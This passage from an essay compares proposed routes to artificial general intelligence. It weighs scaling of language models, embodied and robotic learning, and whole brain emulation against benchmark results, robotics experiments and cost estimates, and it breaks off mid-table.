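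Huang thinks researchers can use the method before they understand why it works. He says he once believed that theory had to come first but "liberated" himself from that idea, and that anyone who waits for a complete theory might not build AI even in 300 years. Li agrees that the engineering has succeeded, but he compares the field to physics in Galileo's time and thinks it needs a fundamental theory before a true age of intelligence can begin.

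Huang's comparison with early aircraft is a good answer to people who say that a system can't be intelligent if nobody can explain it, but a weaker one to people who think the method will stop improving. Hannas and colleagues quote a different comparison from Zhu Songchun, the language-model critic, who says that China's large models have climbed Everest but the goal is the moon.

Huang expects scientific data to keep scaling laws going once language data runs out, but Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that pretraining data is finite. He said that training at 100 times the current scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He thinks the field has returned to an "age of research", in which it needs new ideas as well as bigger computers.

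The Chinchilla formula shows why data matters so much. With the refitted constants, even an infinitely large model trained on only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of about 1.89, no better than a model with ten times Chinchilla's size and data. New kinds of data could overcome this limit, as Huang hopes. But Hoffmann's team fitted the constants to text, so measurements of molecules may not follow the same curve, and they may not teach a model anything useful about other subjects.

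### Checking the list of deficits

In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues listed reasons to doubt that language models would reach AGI, including poor mathematics, weak reasoning, hallucination and limited generalisation. Models improved greatly over the next two years, so each reason needs checking separately.

**Mathematics** is the clearest case of a criticism that is now out of date. Hannas and colleagues thought that outside programs could correct weaknesses in basic mathematics, and Zhu said that large models lacked mathematical reasoning. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026). On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard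 problems run by the research group Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the higher score, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

These results don't refute Zhu's claim that expanding the parameters of existing models could not produce AGI, because developers also added a great deal of reinforcement learning. Critics may have been right that size alone would be insufficient, but any who concluded that language models were a dead end in mathematics were wrong.

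**Reasoning** has improved for much the same reason. Hannas and colleagues argued that making a model write out its steps had helped but could not make up for the lack of a "reasoning engine". Today's models still have no separate reasoning engine, but they prove new theorems without one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics, as thezvi recounts.

Models reason less reliably about unclear goals. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (thezvi, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. That is one commentator's judgement of one model, though it fits the way developers train these systems, since a grader can check a proof much more easily than whether someone chose the right problem.

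**Hallucination**, when a model presents false statements as fact, remains a problem in some leading models. The company Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often they guess when they can't give the correct answer. Its November 2026 article, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in 59% of those cases at its maximum effort setting. Its October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

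These percentages exclude the questions a model got right. If a model couldn't answer 30 of 100 questions correctly, a guessing rate of 59% would produce about 18 wrong answers, while a rate of 4% would produce about one. Hannas and colleagues called hallucination inherent to networks that fill gaps between facts. The low rates from Google are strong evidence against the claim that such networks must guess often, although a model can also lower its rate by declining to answer more questions. The high rates show that better reasoning doesn't automatically fix the problem.

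**Generalisation** is harder to judge. Hannas and colleagues cited the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. People solved about 80% and the best AI systems about 30%. On a later version, ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6 Astra scored 95% and Claude Fable 5.1 90%, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can explore an unfamiliar environment and work out what to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9%. In the same announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI tested the model with software that preserved its reasoning between steps, as MindStudio points out, so comparisons with older models may overstate its advantage.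 MindStudio also reports that the ARC Prize team does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

The specific evidence from 2025 is therefore out of date, but Sutskever's broader complaint that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" is still partly right. He was comparing how much data each needs, and a teenager has seen only a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining. A model that adapts quickly to a new puzzle after training on much of the internet has still needed far more data than a person. That gap need not matter to someone who just wants a capable system, as long as enough data exists to train it.

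### Office work

Models close to AGI should be able to do ordinary professional work. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

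Models also score well below 100% on tests by others. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, the leading scores in November were 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Fable 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026). On a test of analyst work with real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

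That last figure shows how demanding consistency is. A model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly would get all five attempts right about 62% of the time. Even at 91% accuracy, a company that can't tell which answers are wrong has to check all of them. In 2023 Sutskever told Patel that if language models disappointed economically, his best explanation would be poor reliability. *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?*, a Chinese article from August 2026, goes further, arguing in its abstract that developers should mainly aim for trustworthy, usable AI with clear limits instead of AGI built on language models.

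On a more favourable view, the remaining gaps are narrow and shrinking. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick defines AGI as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there. When he asked it to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick says the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations.

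Epoch's results and Mollick's are compatible, because a model can produce an impressive piece of work from a short request and still fall below the standard an employer sets for a particular job. Epoch's test is better evidence about whether a model can replace an employee, because it had a fixed standard and Mollick chose his own tasks. But it is a small test from one research group, and its tasks may resemble the open-ended work that models do worst. Language models can now do skilled professional work, but they can't yet do it dependably.

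### Learning after deployment

Hannas and colleagues also noted that language models can't easily take in new knowledge beyond their context window without retraining. The context window is the amount of text a model can process at once. GPT-6 Astra's is 1.05 million tokens, according to Journal du Net, enough to hold several long novels. A model can use an unfamiliar manual within that window, or detect a mistake and change its approach. But this doesn't change the model's parameters, so a new conversation starts without that information unless someone supplies it again.

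Sutton thinks this is a basic flaw. He told Patel that a language model may state what it expects, but will not change when something else happens. Patel replied that models do adjust while working through a problem. Both are right, but about different kinds of learning. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence for the kind Patel described, since the model has to learn how each environment works as it goes. Sutton means learning that lasts, such as when an employee gradually comes to understand a difficult client.

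Developers can't just leave the training program running, because a network uses the same parameters for many things and an adjustment for one task can damage performance on another. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting, and Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, named it among the major flaws of large models. Developers usually work around it by storing notes outside the model and releasing new versions. Notes work well for facts and instructions, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words.

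The 2026 benchmark results have little bearing on this criticism, because a test that gives the model a fresh start can't show whether it would get better at the job over six months. Supporters of information models can bet that longer context windows, better notes and frequent new versions will be enough. Patel summarizes Sutton as saying that they won't be, and that lasting learning on the job will require a new architecture.

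## The case for embodied models

Information models learn from records of what people and machines have already done. Supporters of embodied models think an intelligent system must also act and find out what its own actions change. They disagree about how much of a body this takes, and the word "embodiment" covers three different claims:

- **The body claim:** intelligence requires a physical body.
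- **The interaction claim:** intelligence requires acting in some world, which may be simulated.
- **The data claim:** intelligence doesn't require a body, but a body is a good source of data.

If the body claim is true, no chatbot can become AGI. If only the interaction claim is true, a program that acts in a simulated apartment could qualify, and perhaps a language model that edits code and runs the tests could too. The data claim is compatible with the information-model route, because developers can record what robots do and train a predictor on the logs.

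In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) define embodiment broadly, in terms of interaction. They count as embodied anything that perceives its environment, acts on it and learns from it, such as an internet router that adapts to the traffic passing through it. They also think social media recommendation systems are closer to embodiment than language models are, because recommendation systems learn almost entirely from how users respond.

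Some authors switch between two meanings of "embodied", having a physical body and interacting with an environment. In *Embodied Intelligence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) define embodied intelligence as resting on a physical entity, but also say that "embodied" refers to interaction with an environment and not simply to a physical object. Mixing these meanings can make an argument for interaction look like an argument for building robots.

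### Brooks and Moravec

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the classic argument for bodies in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). He judged how hard each ability is by how long it took to evolve. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, insects about 450 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Brooks concluded that moving around and reacting to a changing world are the hard part, and that reasoning and language should be fairly simple to add afterwards.

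Brooks built his robots in layers. In one robot, the lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer linked sensors straight to movement, and higher layers could override lower ones. The robot had no central model of the room because it could sense the room directly. Brooks also insisted on testing every stage in the real world. He argued that designers working in a simplified world can unknowingly build a system that depends on the simplifications.

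Hans Moravec, another roboticist, had observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could already match adults at checkers and intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. He also explained this by evolution, which has had far longer to refine seeing and moving than abstract thought.

Moravec's observation has held up well. AI systems now prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades, while robots still struggle with housework. But Brooks expected reasoning to develop after bodily skills, and it developed first, in systems without bodies. This is strong evidence against the claim that intelligence requires a body, at least for abstract reasoning. A supporter can reply that language models got their knowledge from people who had bodies. That is true, and it shows that those people needed bodies to acquire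 the knowledge, but it doesn't show that the models need them too.

The interaction claim has better support, though it comes from animals. Paolo's team cite a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein in which one kitten controlled the movement of a carousel while another rode passively. Both saw the same things, but only the active kitten developed normal vision, so passive data was not enough. The result doesn't show whether machines need interaction too, because neural networks learn differently and many have learned to recognise objects from photographs alone.

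### Zhu Songchun's simulated child

Zhu Songchun, the language-model critic who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has built a research programme called "small data, big task" around the interaction claim. He and his colleagues set out the idea in *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), where they criticise deep learning for doing the reverse, using huge datasets to train systems for narrow tasks such as labelling pictures. Zhu's favourite counterexample is a crow that learned to drop nuts where cars would crack them. It did this without labelled examples, using a goal and some grasp of cause and effect.

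The 2020 paper names five kinds of common sense that a system needs in order to learn a lot from little data: knowing what objects are for, how they behave physically, what other agents intend, what causes what, and which outcomes are worth having. Zhu's team tries to develop these in TongTong, a simulated child.

The team has enlarged TongTong's world in stages, as Zhu describes in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. It began as a desktop with toys, which TongTong learned to pick up, move and stack. The team then added a room for walking and dancing, followed by a flat with a washing machine, parents, grandparents and a younger brother. It later added a kindergarten and a town, where one task was to find out who was responsible for a cat. This required asking different people and combining their answers, so the difficulty is now as much social as physical.

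The Tong Test, which Zhu's institute proposed in 2023, follows from the same ideas. A fixed exam can end up in a model's training data, so the test places an agent in a virtual world that can generate an unlimited number of tasks. It assesses five features: handling endless tasks, setting its own tasks, acting on values, understanding causes, and embodiment. It then sorts agents into five levels.

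Zhu calls TongTong "really the first AGI agent". His evidence, a list of things TongTong can do in surroundings its makers designed, is weak support for such a strong claim. TongTong's ability to learn from little data may also come from the large amount of knowledge its designers supplied in advance. If so, Sutton's bitter lesson implies that systems that learn more for themselves will eventually outperform it. Still, TongTong matters to the wider dispute because it interacts with its surroundings without a physical body. If this programme works, the claim that AGI needs a physical body is wrong.

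### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun agrees that AGI needs a model of how the world works, but he wants most of that model to be learned by watching. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the scene instead of every pixel of a video. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, and a model trained to predict those movements would waste capacity on details that don't matter.

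During training, a program hides part of a video. A network called an encoder turns the visible part $x$ into a list of numbers, or features. A second network, the predictor, uses them to guess the features of the hidden part $y$. Training reduces the error

$$\lVert P(E(x), m) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor and $m$ indicates which part is missing. $\bar{E}$ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. Without some precaution, the encoder could give every video the same features, which would make prediction perfect and useless. The slowly changing copy, which the training program doesn't adjust directly to reduce the error, helps to prevent this.

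In June 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta, he and his colleagues released V-JEPA 2. They trained it on over a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor that also takes the robot's actions into account. To control an arm, the system receives a picture of the desired result. It imagines many possible actions, predicts the features each would lead to, and picks the action $a$ that minimises

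$$\lVert P(E(\text{now}), a) - E(\text{goal}) \rVert_1$$

The arm makes that movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats.

The team tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It picked up an object and put it elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. It needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a model that generated video. This supports LeCun's argument that predicting every pixel is wasteful. However, the tasks were simple, and 16 seconds per action is far too slow for pouring water.

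LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to develop world models. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which he co-wrote, describes a much smaller JEPA with about 15 million parameters, trainable on one graphics processor in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks. The team demonstrated it on fairly simple control tasks, so the result is stronger evidence of efficiency than of general intelligence.

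V-JEPA 2 is weak evidence for the embodied route, because over 99.9% of its training hours were recordings of people's activity. LeCun mainly objects to what language models predict and to their reliance on text. If his approach succeeds, it will be much stronger evidence that AGI needs data beyond text than that it needs a body.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Rich Sutton argue in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) that AI has nearly exhausted what it can learn from human data, at least in mathematics, coding and science. They expect future agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

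Unlike a chatbot, which has many short conversations, each of their agents would have one long stream of experience lasting months or years. It would act through software, sensors or machines as well as words. Its reward would come from the measured consequences of its actions rather than from human feedback, which rewards answers that look good to a person. It could also develop ways of reasoning that people don't use.

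If a user asks for help getting fitter, the agent might receive a reward calculated from heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's feedback could change how much each one counts. The agent gives advice, waits to see how the measurements change, and adjusts. None of this requires a robot, so Silver and Sutton are defending the interaction claim.

Silver and Sutton's best evidence is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated around 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. A proof checker gives exact answers almost immediately, whereas a fitness programme takes months to show an effect that may have other causes. Reinforcement learning has advanced fastest where results are easy to check. Silver and Sutton have shown that experience can take a system beyond human data in such fields, but their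 claim that it will work as well where feedback is slow and ambiguous is still mostly a prediction.

### How a robot turns instructions into movements

Most robot developers take a less pure approach and start with a model already trained on internet data. Google DeepMind's RT-2, introduced in 2023, is a simple example of a vision-language-action model. Its developers took a large model that could answer questions about pictures and trained it further on web data and recordings of people operating robot arms.

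RT-2 represents each movement with eight tokens: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, one for the gripper, and one for whether the task is finished. The developers divided the range of each continuous movement into 256 steps. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way, each step is about 0.4 millimetres. The model receives a camera image and an instruction such as "pour the water", and predicts the eight tokens. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the model predicts again.

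In tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model that lacked its web training. It could choose a rock when asked for an improvised hammer, although the robot recordings contained no such example. But its developers found that web data didn't teach it new movements, so it could only pick things up in ways the robot recordings had shown. This is good evidence for the data claim, since text and pictures helped the model choose objects but it had to learn movements from robot data.

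The largest version of RT-2 could choose only one to three movements a second. The company Physical Intelligence addressed this with its π0 model (2024), which generates 50 movements at once. The model starts with random numbers and refines them in several steps into a smooth motion, which allows control at up to 50 movements a second. The company trained it on about 10,000 hours of robot data.

Models trained to copy people, whether in robotics or text, get few examples of recovering from their own mistakes. For π*0.6 (2025), Physical Intelligence let robots practise, had people correct some of their errors, and trained the model to favour the actions that led to better results. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the robots then got more than twice as much done in the same time. Such a robot starts as an information model and improves as an embodied one, much like language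 models that practise on code.

### From simulation to a real robot

Developers can also train a robot in simulation. They build a virtual copy of the robot and its surroundings, write a reward function, and run thousands of copies in parallel. In a 2021 paper, researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, then transferred the learned controller to a real robot.

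The difficulty is that a simulator gets some things wrong, such as friction, the weight of an object or the delay in a motor. An agent can learn to exploit these errors, as Brooks warned. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which changes the simulator's settings $\xi$ from one attempt to the next. Training then looks for behaviour $\theta$ with the highest average reward across all of them:

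$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[ R(\theta, \xi) \right]$$

If an agent can cope with a slippery jug, a heavy jug and a slow motor in simulation, the real jug may seem like just another variation.

In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated practice. A conventional algorithm worked out the moves, so the hand had to learn only how to perform them. On a hard scramble, the real hand got at least halfway through the required moves in 60% of attempts and finished in 20%. Simulation had taught it a delicate skill, but it could not perform that skill reliably even after so much practice.

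Walking skills transfer from simulation to real robots better than object-handling skills do, partly because a robot's own legs are easier to model than everything it might touch. Zheng and colleagues say that large simulation platforms are still inadequate for complex objects, changing interactions and physics. They say domain randomisation and human corrections help narrow the gap between simulation and reality, but they list that gap among the problems that still urgently need solving.

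### The reasons Chinese researchers give

Embodiment has particularly wide support in China, including from the government. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from leading Chinese scientists, whose views are quite different. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls embodied intelligence "the only way for the sustainable development of artificial intelligence". Lu Cewu and Wang He say that large models' lack of physical interaction has become a bottleneck on the path to AGI. Pu Muming, who also wants AI to borrow more from the brain, thinks a language model can serve as a robot's brain, which makes the body an addition to an information model.

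Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin write that embodied AI is widely seen as either an essential pathway to AGI or part of its definition. Including embodiment in the definition, as the coffee test does, makes a body necessary for AGI but doesn't show that a body would help a machine prove theorems.

Hannas and colleagues also list what they call the theoretical advantages of embodiment. One is that agents tied to sensors and real constraints should hallucinate less. This is plausible, since a robot that reaches for a missing cup quickly discovers its mistake, but it gets no such correction about a historical date. Google's recent models, which have no bodies, also achieved low rates of guessing. Another proposed advantage is that agents will pick up social and emotional intelligence by dealing with people. They may, but chatbots deal with people too, so this supports interaction and not necessarily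 embodiment.

The advantage of embodied models with the best evidence is that robots can copy what they learn to one another, which people can't do. In the Open X-Embodiment project (2023), researchers pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. A model trained on this data succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods that individual laboratories had developed for their own robots. Several Chinese centres are pursuing the same idea. One in Shanghai has a simulation platform that can train 100 kinds of robot with a single codebase.

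Zheng and colleagues argue that embodied systems should also cope better with the unfamiliar. A recognition system trained on a fixed database does worse on new kinds of objects, whereas an embodied agent can interact with a new object and adjust. The argument is sensible, but they don't report an experiment comparing the two kinds of system.

Most of the evidence that Hannas and colleagues gather concerns plans, research centres and publications. It shows that Chinese institutions take embodiment seriously, but not that embodiment leads to AGI. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how well Chinese teams transfer abilities from simulation to the real world, and that the research may simply produce more useful robots.

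### Slow data and worn-out robots

In practice, embodied agents can get data only as fast as robots can collect it, although Hannas and colleagues say that only the size and variety of the universe limit the data available. In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google described an experiment in which up to 14 robot arms made over 800,000 grasp attempts in two months to learn a single skill, picking up objects. The grippers wore down unevenly during the experiment, so the same commands no longer had exactly the same effects.

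Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026) reports that experts at the World Robot Conference in Beijing put embodied AI at least five years behind language models. They blamed scarce data, small models and fragmented technology. One of them, Zhang Jianzhong, runs a company that makes graphics processors, so he would benefit if robot developers decided they needed bigger models. Chen (2026), in *China's robot firms' lament*, also reports that Chinese robot companies lack enough data and a good "brain". A five-year lag isn't necessarily a bad sign for embodied models, since ChatGPT didn't exist five years earlier.

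One reply is that a large fleet of robots will solve the data problem. Anadolu's *China's humanoid robotics sector is advancing rapidly* (2026) quotes speakers who said that China produced about 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and expects to make over 100,000 in 2026. If the 20,000 robots each recorded 2,000 hours of work a year, they would produce 40 million hours of data, or 4,000 times what Physical Intelligence used for π0. However, the amount of useful data would be much smaller if thousands of robots repeated the same task. The robots also have to be good enough for someone to want to put them to work before they can collect this data.

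Wang Xiaogang, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, would rather have robots learn from people. In *SenseTime Co-founder Calls for a Human-Centred Reset of Embodied AI* (Zhang, 2026), he says robots will never understand the physical world from articles or pictures, and that developers should start from human interaction with it. He wants the intelligence to be in a world model that can adapt to different bodies. This would avoid much of the cost and wear of collecting data with robots, since people already handle objects all day. But it also gives up much of the case for embodiment. If recordings of human hands can teach a robot most of what it needs, the robot doesn't have to learn by acting, and the remaining dispute with supporters of information models is about which recordings to use.

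### Zhu's objection to the boom

Investors are funding embodied AI even though these questions remain unsettled. In China, 168 embodied AI companies raised 32.9 billion yuan (about $4.6 billion) in 2025, nearly four times the previous year's total, according to Cheng in *LimX Dynamics founder says embodied intelligence is just getting started*. Zhu has become a critic of the boom, though he might seem an obvious beneficiary.

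In July 2026 Zhu returned to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for the first time since 2019. He told China's AI industry not to let "faith in Musk" lead it astray, and the warning became the headline of an interview by 晓静 (2026), *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*. Elon Musk's company Tesla makes Optimus, one of the best-known humanoid robots. In an interview with the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, which Geopolitechs reproduced, Zhu also said that most company leaders who talk of AGI and going to Mars haven't researched AGI deeply and use the term to raise money.

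Zhu's position is consistent with his own work. TongTong learned in a simulated world, so a factory full of humanoids adds little to the kind of intelligence he is trying to develop. He also leads a rival programme, so he has an interest in taking this position, but some people who build robots have similar worries. According to gmt8press, Zhang Ruirui, who founded a humanoid robot centre in Chengdu, said that some companies concentrate too much on "shape" and too little on "intelligence". He also said that short battery life and low load capacity make it hard for humanoids to meet factories' needs for continuous production in the near future.

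Ding (2026), in *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector*, likewise thinks the industry's progress has been oversold, and introduces a translation of a long Chinese investigation called "The Money Game of Embodied AI". Zhang Wei, who founded the robot maker LimX Dynamics, disagrees and expects 2026 to be the first year of real deployment. Sales to factories that keep using the robots would be good evidence for his view. Such sales would show that embodied AI is useful, but Zhu complains that the industry has confused usefulness with progress towards AGI.

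## The case for brain emulation, and how far it has come

Supporters of brain emulation start from the human brain, the only kind of system that everyone agrees is generally intelligent. Its existence shows that general intelligence is physically possible, and an accurate enough copy should be able to do what the original could. Engineers wouldn't have to settle whether prediction leads to understanding, or which rewards to give a robot, because the copy would work the same way the brain does.

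The existence of brains shows that general intelligence is possible. That is encouraging for every route to AGI, but it isn't enough to justify copying brains. The case for emulation also depends on the claim that people could copy a brain before understanding how it thinks.

### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) defended this claim in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford. They pointed out that someone can know how a piece of the brain is wired and how it responds to signals without knowing why it has that structure. They argued that an emulation needs only a database of the brain's parts and connections, plus the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, so engineers could run the emulation without knowing how the brain produces intelligence.

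A programmer can emulate an old games console by reproducing its processor and memory in software. The original games then run, even if the programmer has never played them. The programmer can ignore the electrical behaviour of the console's transistors, because only the stored bits and the rules for changing them affect the game. Nobody yet knows which features of a brain an emulation must reproduce and which it can ignore.

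Sandberg and Bostrom also gave a formal definition of emulation. Suppose a system has a state $x$, receives inputs $I$ and produces outputs $O$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

One system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the other system if its update rule $f$ is also the same, apart from a relabelling of the states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if a user asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

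No copy could match a brain exactly for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences between the copy and the original grow until the two do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise, so that the copy does something the original might well have done.

They also thought emulation had a clearer goal than AI, where nobody could measure how far off success was. This advantage has proved smaller than they expected. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field still has no standard way to judge an emulation and has yet to settle a central question, which is what biological details a faithful copy needs.

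It is plausible that people could emulate a brain without understanding how the whole of it works. They would still have to know the local rules for neurons and synapses, and finding those rules turns out to be most of the difficulty.

### From a dead brain to a running model

The 2008 roadmap begins with scanning. Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, stain it, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. Software then lines up the images, removes noise, traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses, identifies cell types and estimates the numbers the model needs. A computer uses the results to simulate the neurons. Finally, engineers connect the simulated brain to a simulated body in an environment it can see, hear, smell, taste and touch.

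Zanichelli and colleagues organise the work around three capabilities: recording brain activity, mapping brain structure and modelling the brain on a computer. Recordings, which have to be made while the animal is alive, provide data for setting a model's parameters and for checking whether the finished model behaves like the real brain.

**Recording** is the weakest of these capabilities. Thin electrodes can detect individual spikes (neurons' electrical pulses), but usually in a few thousand neurons at most. In calcium imaging, researchers genetically alter an animal so that its neurons glow when active, then film them through a microscope. This has captured about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, but it is usually too slow to separate individual spikes. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm.

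Sampling all 86 billion neurons in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion measurements a second. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), current imaging can sample a million neurons about 20 times a second. That is 20 million measurements a second, 860,000 times fewer. Better cameras alone won't close the gap, because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

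**Mapping** has improved faster, partly because a preserved brain can be imaged slowly. The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Most of the remaining labour is proofreading, in which people fix errors where software has split one neuron into pieces or merged two into one. Schons says that Google's PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing program, cuts this work about 80-fold. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue up to 20 times so that ordinary light microscopes can show synapses. Researchers can also stain particular proteins in the swollen tissue, whereas electron microscopes produce grey images with little information about chemistry.

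**Modelling** starts with an equation for each neuron. A common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

$$\tau \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -(V_i - V_{\text{rest}}) + \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j(t)$$

Here $V_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$, which leaks back towards its resting value $V_{\text{rest}}$ at a speed set by $\tau$. When a neuron $j$ that connects to neuron $i$ fires, it adds a signal $s_j(t)$ multiplied by the strength $w_{ij}$ of the connection. If the voltage reaches a threshold, neuron $i$ fires and its voltage resets. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and track the channels that let charged particles through its membrane.

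*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a later web version of the report, sets a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of their synapses and a variety of cell types, and it must run on the timescale of spikes. Even an integrate-and-fire model can meet this standard. The standard doesn't require long-term learning, although Schons considers changes in wiring essential to any viable emulation.

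### What a human brain would take

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, so estimates for the human brain extrapolate from projections for the mouse. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain is roughly 2,200 to 3,600 times larger by volume, so imaging one at the same speed would take 220,000 to 360,000 microscope-years, or 22 to 36 years with 10,000 microscopes.

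Wellcome expected the imaging to cost $200–300 million and the proofreading another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons. At the same price per neuron, proofreading a human brain would cost about $9–26 trillion.

Schons now thinks that newer methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Scaling that up 1,000 times for a human brain gives about $100 billion for the first map, and later ones would be cheaper because the microscopes would already exist. This estimate is far more manageable, but it depends on tools tested on small pieces of tissue also working on a whole brain. The cost per neuron would have to fall to one cent to bring a human map down to about $1 billion.

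The images would also need a great deal of storage. Each cubic millimetre contains $10^{15}$ voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 nanometres on each side. A human brain of 1 to 1.4 million cubic millimetres would therefore produce 1 to 1.4 zettabytes (billion terabytes) at one byte per voxel, or twice that at two bytes. Zanichelli and colleagues report compression methods that shrink such data up to 128-fold, which would leave roughly 10 exabytes (10 million terabytes).

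Running the brain is a separate problem. Take a fairly detailed model with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, which the computer updates 10,000 times a second. Each synapse needs about eight operations per update, or 80,000 a second, and each neuron needs about 3.45 million a second. The total is

$$(1.7\times10^{14})(8\times10^{4}) + (8.6\times10^{10})(3.45\times10^{6}) \approx 1.4\times10^{19}$$

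operations a second. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do about $67\times10^{12}$ operations a second of the kind that this model needs. Dividing one by the other gives about 209,000 chips.

Most of that work is unnecessary. Synapses account for 98% of it, and a neuron fires only a few times a second on average, so at nearly every update no spike has arrived. A program can instead update a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating how the synapse has changed since the last one. If neurons fire once a second on average and each update takes 100 operations, the synapses need only $1.7\times10^{16}$ operations a second. The total falls to about $3.2\times10^{17}$, which about 4,800 chips could handle if they lost no time passing messages.

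Memory then becomes the limit, because the chips must store every synapse even when it is idle. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes.

| Requirement | Amount | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, updating every synapse at every step | $1.4\times10^{19}$ operations a second | About 209,000 |
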